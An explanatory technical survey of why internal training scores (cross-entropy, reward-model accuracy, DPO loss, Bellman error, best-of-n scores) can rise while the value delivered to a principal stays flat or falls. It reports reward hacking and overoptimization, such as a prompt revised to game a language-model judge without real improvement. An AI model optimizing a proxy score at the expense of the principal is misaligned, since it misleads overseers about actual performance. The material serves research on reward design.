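# Measuring an AI system's success by its learned objective instead of the principal's

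## What it means to score a system by its own learned objective

Developers train an AI system by choosing a number and adjusting the system until the number improves. For a language model, the number may measure how well it predicts the next word, how highly a second network rates its answers, or what grade another language model gives them. The number is a *learned objective* if it comes from a model fitted to data, and an *internal score* is a measure of success that developers calculate from that objective. The *principal* is the person or organization the system exists to serve. An output's *true reward* is how well it serves the principal, whether or not anyone can measure that, and its *true loss* is the same quantity with the sign reversed. An internal score can rise while the true reward stays flat or falls, and a developer who watches only the internal score will not notice.

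Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, treat training rewards purely as a tool for producing the behavior the principal cares about. In their toy example, one small network decides whether to attempt a problem and another decides whether to flag the attempt as wrong. The principal assigns a value of 1.0 to an unflagged correct answer, 0.1 to a decision not to answer, and −1.0 to an unflagged wrong answer. The networks train on a set of rewards different from these values. An outer program keeps switching among several such sets, looking for the one that produces the behavior worth most to the principal.

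Outside a toy example, nobody can write the principal's values down in a table. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the true reward to represent qualities such as the correctness of a proof or the helpfulness of a reply. They assume that the designer does not know the true reward and works from an imperfect estimate. That estimate may come from the same model that writes the answers, in which case the system is close to grading its own work. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls the true reward an idealization because expert reviewers and independently written tests are also imperfect, and asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation actually measures. An *independent measure* is therefore a success figure whose errors do not come from the learned objective, even if it has errors of its own.

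### Internal scores along the pipeline

A chat model goes through several stages of training, each with its own internal score. In pretraining, the model reads a large body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. The internal score is the average loss on text that developers kept out of training. The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate demonstrations. In the open pipeline that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) documents, this stage applies the same next-token loss to prompts paired with responses, so the score now measures how well the model predicts a demonstrator's wording.

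Next, developers collect preference data by having a labeler mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. Tülu 3, an open training recipe that Lambert (2025) uses as an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, has about a million such pairs. This stage produces a dataset and no trained model, so the natural figure to report is how often labelers agree. Often the labeler is a language model. The target is then one model's approximation of human values, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out, and it has that model's blind spots.

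Developers use the preference data to train a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a single number. Its internal score is accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which it ranks the answers as the labelers did. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put the usual maximum at 60 to 75 percent. How to read an accuracy figure depends on how many answers the model chooses among. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, the model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing earns 25 percent, compared with 50 percent on a test that uses pairs.

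In reinforcement learning the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and small updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model at this point a *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible output $y$ a probability for a given prompt $x$. A language model builds up that probability one token at a time:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

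The *reference policy* is the model as it stood before the optimization, with its parameters frozen at their starting values $\theta_0$: $\pi_{\text{ref}} = \pi_{\theta_0}$. *KL divergence* measures, in units called nats, how far the policy has moved from it:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the new policy often produces outputs that the old one rarely produced. Lambert gives the usual training goal as the average reward-model score minus $\beta$ times this divergence. Developers choose $\beta$ to set how tightly the penalty holds the model near its starting point. The internal score is the average reward. Lambert and Calandra say that common practice is to assume the model is improving as long as this score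 goes up.

Several current methods replace the reward model's score with another measure. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model, so its score is the loss on those pairs. Some 2026 recipes end by training one student model to match the probabilities of several specialist teachers, but a close match does not show that the teachers learned the right thing. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as a check on the final answer to a math problem. The pass rate is not strictly an internal score, because nobody fitted the rule to data, but it is still narrow. Wang and colleagues note that a check on the answer gives the same credit to a sound derivation and a lucky guess.

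The final evaluation scores also often come from a trained model. The evaluation in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), a paper on training models for open-ended writing, is fairly typical. It reports win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two chat tests judged by a language model, and an average grade from GPT-4.1-mini on a third, MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini, from the same developer, helped construct the training reward. Such a grade is independent of the learned objective only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

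### Two senses of "units"

An internal score can be the wrong measure in two ways. Its scale may be arbitrary, with no natural zero or unit size, or its standard of success may differ from the principal's.

Suppose that a system has three candidate answers, worth 2, 5 and 4 to the principal, and that its learned objective scores them 1, 3 and 6. The system picks the third answer and reports a 6. *Regret* is the true reward of the best available policy minus that of the policy the system follows. With $J(\pi)$ for the average true reward under a policy,

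$$\text{Regret}(\hat{\pi}) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi) - J(\hat{\pi})$$

and here it is 5 − 4 = 1. The table sets this case beside three variations on the scores, with the true rewards held at 2, 5 and 4.

| Scoring rule | Scores | Answer picked | Score reported | Score minus true reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1, 3, 6 | third | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Original times ten | 10, 30, 60 | third | 60 | 56 | 1 |
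| Original minus two | −1, 1, 4 | third | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| True reward plus 100 | 102, 105, 104 | second | 105 | 100 | 0 |

Multiplying every score by ten changes the reported score, but the system still picks the same answer and the principal is no better or worse off. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, in reinforcement learning, multiplying a reward function by any positive number does not change how it ranks whole courses of action.

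Reward models have a similar freedom. Developers usually fit them so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a labeler will prefer (the Bradley–Terry model), so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 6 on one prompt and 3 on another is therefore no evidence that the first answer is better. An average over a fixed set of prompts is somewhat more useful, because the constants cancel when a developer compares two policies on the same set, but a single policy's average still has no meaningful zero point.

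In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted rate at which labelers will prefer the higher-scoring one. A difference of 2 corresponds to a rate of about 88 percent. Labelers may be nearly unanimous about a misspelled word and evenly split over an error that only an expert would spot, so the score difference can be larger for the less important error, which might not be what the principal would hope.

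Rescaling the scores cannot fix the original example, because any rescaling that preserves their order leaves the third answer ahead of the second. The fault is in the learned objective itself, and *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows how such a fault can enter a reward model that fits its data perfectly. Labelers who are not paying full attention may fall back on a habit, such as favoring familiar formats or concise answers. Bradley–Terry scores can represent that habit exactly, and they then reverse the labelers' considered ranking wherever the habit outweighs the difference in merit the labelers noticed.

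Some reward models for robots learn to estimate progress on a task from the time elapsed in recordings. When a robot moves to no effect or loses something it had achieved, time passes without progress, and *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that most of the models it evaluates still track elapsed time in these cases. The evidence from language models is often less direct. In the *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), the developers of a Portuguese language model hypothesize that declines at the preference stage came from a reward model that favored answers that did not strictly follow the task's constraints.

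The last row of the table shows the opposite case. Its score equals the true reward plus 100, so an answer worth 5 scores 105. That number is badly wrong, but the score is harmless for choosing between answers because it puts them in the right order. Wang and colleagues define a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's ordering. By that definition, the rewards in the other three rows are misspecified and the one in the last row is not.

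The gap between score and true reward is a poor way to tell these cases apart. In the third row the gap is zero because the system reports 4 for an answer worth 4, but it passed over a better one. In the last row the gap is 100 and the choice is right. Changing the offset can produce any gap, so the gap is meaningless unless both quantities are on a common scale. Wahi therefore reserves the gap for rewards with a declared common scale, and suggests also reporting how much it has grown from the reference policy. Subtracting the reference policy's gap removes an arbitrary constant but not an arbitrary multiplier.

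A common scale would have to meet requirements like those *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* sets for robots, where a score counts as absolute progress only if it has an anchor, a declared scale and a measured response to the state of the task. Scores learned from preferences do not meet these requirements and can only rank items like those in the training comparisons. The principal's scores can have the same limitation. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, ask readers to treat their values of 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 more as a ranking than as magnitudes.

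### Selecting the best of several answers

A developer can optimize against a score without retraining the model at all. *Best-of-n* draws $n$ outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score $\hat{r}$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1, \dots, y_n\}} \hat{r}(x, y_i), \qquad y_i \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

If the reference policy produces the three answers equally often, then under the original scores the principal gets 3.67 on average from one draw and 4.19 from the highest-scoring of three. With more draws, that average falls back toward 4, because the third answer, which has the top score, is increasingly chosen over the second, which has the most value. The average score meanwhile climbs from 3.33 toward 6. This is *overoptimization*, in which further optimization raises the internal score while true reward falls. It can begin close to the reference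 policy, since a bound that Wahi quotes, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, puts best-of-three within 0.43 nats of it. Under the score in the table's last row, true reward plus 100, more draws could only help.

The claim that multiplying the scores changes nothing holds for a system that picks the highest-scoring answer, but not for training with a KL penalty, where multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. If the three answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 5, the policy that best meets the training goal gives the third answer a probability of 52 percent. Multiplying the scores by ten raises that probability to above 99 percent. Adding a constant to every score makes no difference in either setting.

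### Goodhart's law and objective mismatch

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model does get better at what the score measures, but the score was never quite the right measure. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic process kept revising a model's instructions to raise its scores from a language-model judge. After one revision adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, the pass rate for the model's stated reasons rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. But the system's precision in identifying defects,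 which was the real goal, did not change.

Part of this problem has an earlier name, *objective mismatch*. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) studied controllers that learn to predict how a physical system will respond and then plan with those predictions. Training improves the predictions, but the user wants the controller to complete a task. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, the researchers started with a prediction model whose controller earned a reward of 176. They then adjusted the model's last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, to make the controller worse without reducing predictive accuracy. The reward fell to 98, while the accuracy score improved slightly. Because they searched for this result deliberately, it proves that such models exist, not that ordinary training finds them. But they also compared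 1,000 models for the cart and 2,400 for a simulated running robot, and saw no clear relation between accuracy and reward on data from the full range of situations.

Lambert and Calandra applied the term "objective mismatch" to language models. They argue that the reward model, the policy and the final evaluation are numerically decoupled, and that developers assume an unproven correlation between reward-model score and later performance. The term fits systems whose separate components are optimized or evaluated using different numbers. It fits less well when the model that writes the answer also scores it, since the two numbers may then agree perfectly and both be wrong.

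## What a low training loss shows and what it leaves open

A training loss measures how well a model fits its data under one formula. Developers of chat models usually use up to three such losses before any reinforcement learning: cross-entropy on demonstrations, the pairwise loss of a reward model, and the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO). For each formula, one can work out which models reach the lowest loss, and some of those models would serve the principal badly.

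### Cross-entropy on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the negative log-probability of what the demonstrators wrote. If $p$ is the distribution of the demonstrators' answers to a prompt, the average loss for a whole answer splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how much the demonstrators' answers vary, and training cannot reduce it. The rest of the loss is zero when the model gives each answer exactly as often as the demonstrators do. A low loss therefore shows that the model imitates the demonstrators well. Developers rarely know $H(p)$, so they cannot tell from the loss alone how much the model has left to learn.

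A model trained to imitate demonstrators also learns their mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half its answers. Suppose half the demonstrations for a question contain the true answer and half the false one. A model that gives each answer half the time has a loss of 0.69, the lowest possible. A model that gives the true answer 99 percent of the time has a loss of 2.31.

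Developers usually average the loss over tokens, which can hide an important error. If one token in a 500-token solution decides whether the answer is right, a model that gives that token a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.9 has an average loss only 0.009 higher. The loss is also computed by predicting each token from the demonstrator's preceding text, whereas a model in use has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

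The training loss also does not measure skills outside the demonstrations. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, starting from the same unfinished model. Two versions of fine-tuning lowered scores on six general benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning left them roughly unchanged. The paper suggests using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, to predict whether reinforcement learning will help it. Models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher one afterwards.

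### The pairwise loss of a reward model

The Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into the probability that a labeler prefers the first answer:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Developers fit the reward model $r$ to $N$ comparisons, each with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, by minimizing

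$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. A margin of 2 in favor of the preferred answer gives a loss of 0.13, and the same margin in the wrong direction gives 2.13.

Disagreement among labelers also limits how low the average loss can go. If three quarters of them prefer one answer, the lowest average loss on that pair is 0.56, reached when that answer scores 1.10 higher than the other. A larger difference raises the loss. When a dataset has only one label per pair, a network can get below this limit on its training data by memorizing which answer the labeler chose. A low loss on new comparisons is better evidence, because it shows that differences in score predict which of two answers to the same prompt labelers will choose.

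It shows nothing about the level of the scores, because a constant $c(x)$ for each prompt cancels out of the loss. If $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$, then

$$r'(x,y^+) - r'(x,y^-) = r(x,y^+) + c(x) - r(x,y^-) - c(x) = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

*Poolwise* (2026), a paper on using reward models to select answers across prompts, points out that pairwise accuracy and the ranking within each prompt stay the same too. The table shows two reward models that differ only in this way.

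| | Prompt 1, preferred | Prompt 1, rejected | Prompt 2, preferred | Prompt 2, rejected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Model B | 1 | −1 | 10 | 8 | 0.13 |

Model A scores the rejected answer to the first prompt above the preferred answer to the second, while model B scores the rejected answer to the second prompt above the preferred answer to the first. Both models score the same four answers, so model B's higher average, 4.5 against 3.5, doesn't mean better answers.

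More data of the same kind would not settle this, because labelers only compare answers to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) states that comparisons among a fixed set of items determine their scores, up to a single shared constant, only if they connect all the items, directly or through a chain. If labelers compare items within a domain such as code but never across domains, the data gives no basis for comparing scores between domains. A trained network will still assign scores at some level for each prompt, but the labelers' judgments did not determine that level.

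This is a practical problem for a developer who applies one cutoff score to answers from many prompts, for instance to choose training data. One alternative is to train the reward model to predict absolute ratings. As *Poolwise* notes, squared error on ratings does penalize a shift away from a prompt's average rating. The scores are then only as comparable across prompts as the ratings themselves.

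### What the DPO loss constrains

DPO makes use of the same cancellation. For a given reward, the policy that best meets the usual goal of reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

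Computing $Z(x)$ is expensive because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. What remains is the *implicit reward*, $\beta$ times the log ratio of policy to reference, and Rafailov and colleagues put it straight into the pairwise loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

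This loss depends only on the margin between two log ratios, and the margin can grow while the preferred and rejected answers both become less likely. In the table below, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference policy gives both answers the same probability.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 | 0.69 |
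| Policy A | 79.2% | 0.79% | 20% | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Policy B | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 0.46 | 0.49 |

Both trained policies make the preferred answer 100 times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss. The developer wanted policy A. Under policy B, the preferred answer is a quarter as likely as it was before training, and labelers never compared nine in ten of the policy's answers with any other answer.

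Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect *likelihood displacement*. Several groups had already observed it, and some blamed complications such as long answers or large datasets. Razin and colleagues removed both by training each model with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Variants such as "yes" were among the tokens that gained most probability, so the change would have mattered little to the principal. The result was worse when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", because the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and its opposite, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained most.

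The researchers attribute this to how the network represents the two answers. Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. If the network represents the answers in similar ways, these pushes largely cancel. Probability then moves to outputs that fit the remaining difference between the two, and those outputs may be unrelated to the preferred answer or mean the opposite. The same thing happened in a realistic setting, when the researchers used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Removing the training pairs with the most similar internal representations prevented the decline, and worked better than adding an imitation term to the loss.

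Later work has confirmed the effect and partly explained why the loss allows it. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both answers lose probability on test data too. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that DPO tends to harm performance on mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct, so displaced probability is likely to land on a wrong one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in a small model the lost probability concentrated on outputs that were already highly probable.

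*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss fits two optimization problems. The intended problem penalizes movement away from the reference policy on every answer, while the other penalizes it only on answers in the preference data. If some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward, the solution to the second problem cuts every compared answer to at most $1/e$, or 37 percent, of its reference probability. This bound arises because the KL penalty uses the function $t \log t$, where $t$ is the ratio of new to reference probability, and that function is lowest at $t = 1/e$. The researchers replaced it with $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the new loss reduced this drop in probability, called displacement, and performed about as well as DPO.

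A model may be unable to write good answers even if its implicit reward ranks answers almost perfectly. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on pairs of routes through a graph. In each pair, only the preferred route was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward ranked the correct route higher in 99.3 percent of new pairs, but the model generated no correct cycles.

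Their theorem shows how this is possible. An implicit reward can separate all correct answers from all incorrect ones by a margin $\delta$ even if the total probability of a correct answer grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. A model that started with one chance in a trillion of writing a correct answer could then end up with at most about two chances in a hundred million.

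### The Bellman error in value learning

Shared errors can also cancel in reinforcement learning, when a system learns to estimate the long-run value of its actions. A value function $Q(s,a)$ predicts the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with each later step discounted by a factor $\gamma$. For the true values, $Q(s,a)$ equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value at the next step. The *Bellman error* is the difference between the two sides:

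$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\right]$$

Developers can compute the Bellman error from recorded experience, but they usually don't know the true values. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that this error can be zero even when the value estimates are far from correct. For example, suppose every reward in two states is zero, so both true values are zero, and the data contains only the step from the first state to the second. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a system could estimate the first value at 99 and the second at 100. The Bellman error on the data would then be 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0. Multiplying both estimates by a million would leave the error at zero.

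Complete data removes this extreme case. If the Bellman error is zero everywhere, the values are right. Otherwise, the average value error is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average Bellman error. Researchers who study surrogate losses look for guarantees of this kind, but this one is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. In experiments on standard benchmarks, Fujimoto and colleagues found that minimizing the Bellman error directly gave a lower Bellman error but worse values than the iterative method fitted Q-evaluation.

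### Does held-out accuracy predict the trained policy?

Developers more often judge a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons than by its loss. Accuracy depends only on which answer the model scores higher, not on how much higher. It also depends on whose preferences supply the labels. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of generally good answers that differ mainly in how well they suit one user. The best reward model chose correctly in at most 75.94 percent of cases in any subject area. The models were not shown the user's profile, so this result mostly reflects how far individual tastes overlap with general ones.

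A reward model's accuracy is a good guide to how well it will work in best-of-n sampling. The method only requires the right answer to rank first among the candidates, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. *RewardBench 2* used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers per prompt from one language model, on seven standard evaluations. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and their average results on these evaluations was 0.87.

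The results were different for reinforcement learning. The same researchers trained a policy with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Policies were much worse when the reward model had been built on a different line of models from the policy, even if its benchmark score was among the highest. They were also worse when the prompts used to train the reward model did not match those used for PPO. *RewardBench 2* therefore advises developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model within their own setup instead of downloading the model.

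One reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning uses the size of the margins. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the variance of a reward model's scores over the outputs that the policy actually produces:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\right]$$

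Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, raise the probability of outputs that score above the policy's current average. Suppose that a policy nearly always writes one of three answers, worth 2, 5 and 4 to the principal, and that a reward model with a range from −1 to 1 scores them 0.49, 0.51 and 0.50. The reward model ranks the answers correctly, but their scores are so close to the average that the policy barely changes. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is provably at least proportional to the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's outputs, raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

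A more accurate reward model can therefore be worse for training. In a simplified setting, with exact gradients and a separate parameter for every output, the researchers prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with one that misorders almost every pair of outputs. The inaccurate model only has to score one very good output much higher than all the others.

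The researchers tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a *gold reward model* standing in for the principal. Five ordinary reward models had accuracies of 59 to 66 percent on the policy's own outputs. A sixth kept the gold model's ranking but squeezed the scores together, so it had perfect accuracy and low variance. Training on it raised the gold reward more slowly than training on less accurate models. After one pass through the data, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. The negative correlation is partly due to the sixth model, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94, though this is based on only six reward models.

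High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance had the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not improve. Variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's usual outputs but not to another's. This might help explain why shared lineage mattered in *RewardBench 2*.

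Accuracy also counts all ranking errors equally, although their effects on training differ. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong score usually does little harm if it is below the policy's average or belongs to an output the policy almost never writes. Some errors help. If a policy often writes a mediocre answer and rarely an excellent one, accurate scores can make it settle on the mediocre answer for a very long time, and scoring that answer too low prevents this.

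The researchers trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the gains in gold reward. The rank correlation between these gains and the reward models' accuracy stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A revised measure, which ignores misranked answers that score below the policy's average, usually did better but did not exceed 0.4 either. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues also found only a weak relation between accuracy and regret. Accuracy predicted regret better when they tested more answers per prompt, and for a fixed labeling budget this helped more than adding prompts.

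Some reward models write out their reasoning before choosing an answer, so researchers can check the reasoning as well as the choice. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted a choice as correct only if its stated reasons also matched a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written critiques, the correlation with the quality of the trained policy was 0.366 for ordinary accuracy and 0.947 for the stricter score. On two other benchmarks, using the stricter score raised the correlation from 0.382 to 0.924 and from 0.220 to 0.963.

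The gap may be smaller in general than in these results. The study used only a handful of reward models to train policies, and their accuracies on HelpSteer3 were all between about 73 and 76 percent, too narrow a range for ordinary accuracy to predict much. The stricter score also depends on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which both wrote the reference explanations and judged the match.

The same study also compared two reward models directly, without relying on those correlations. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had accuracies of 74.1 and 74.7 percent on HelpSteer3, and their scores were just as close on the other two benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same policy under the same conditions. The reward-model score rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests of science, coding and general tasks, the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and its performance collapsed with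 RRM-32B.

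## Reward-model scores after optimization

Accuracy on new comparisons describes a reward model before anyone optimizes against it. Optimization then favors the answers that score highest. Some of these are good, and the reward model overrates others. The scores of the favored answers are therefore too high on average, even if the model's errors average zero over all answers.

### Why selection inflates a score

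Suppose that the true rewards of a policy's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-100 sampling selects an output with an average score of about 3.55. Because true reward and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of that score on average. The principal therefore gets an average true reward of about 1.77, compared with 2.51 if the output were chosen by true reward.

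Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If the true reward $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normal with mean zero, the expected true reward of an output with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

The table applies this to best-of-100 with three reward models whose errors differ in size.

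| Standard deviation of the error | Score reported | True reward delivered | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

The least accurate of the three reward models gives its selected answers the highest scores, but those answers are the least valuable to the principal. A developer who compared the models by these scores would choose the worst one.

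Drawing more answers widens the gap between the selected answer's score and its true reward. If true reward and error both have standard deviation 1, the best of 1,000 answers has an average score of 4.58 but an average true reward of 2.29. The true reward still rises with every extra draw, so the score remains useful for choosing answers. A developer who knew both variances could correct the score, in this case by halving it. The variance of the error is usually unknown, but a second reward model with independent errors would rate the selected answer at 2.29 on average.

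Reinforcement-learning researchers had seen this effect decades earlier. Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, updates its value estimates using the highest estimate at the next step, so the same estimates both select an action and evaluate it. In 1993 Thrun and Schwartz showed that if the errors in these estimates are spread evenly between −ε and ε, this can inflate the result by up to $\gamma\varepsilon(m-1)/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the number of actions. With ten actions, that is 0.82ε before discounting. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver proved that errors from any source can cause overestimation, even if they average zero across the actions. They also found overestimation in DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that plays Atari games. In some games DQN's value estimates ended far above the rewards it earned, and its scores dropped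 when the overestimation began. Their remedy, Double DQN, selects an action with one network and evaluates it with an older copy of that network. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes this as a partial fix, which makes sense because a network and its older copy share some of their errors.

### The gold reward model experiment

To measure inflation in a real reward model, researchers need the true reward of many optimized outputs, and human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of the principal. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized against each smaller model, using best-of-n and PPO, and scored the results with both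 that model and the gold model.

The smaller model's score kept climbing as optimization went on, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. The researchers fitted a curve to the gold score for each method. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $R$ as the gain in gold score, the curves are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

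Here $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline. Both depend on the reward model and on how much data it was trained on, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks 1.25 above its starting level at a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. By 60,000 draws, or 10 nats, the gain falls to 1.16. If the curve holds that far, the gain reaches zero at four times the peak's divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its own peak.

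The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, and it held when they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the smaller model's own score, so a developer cannot use these curves to infer the gold score from a reported one.

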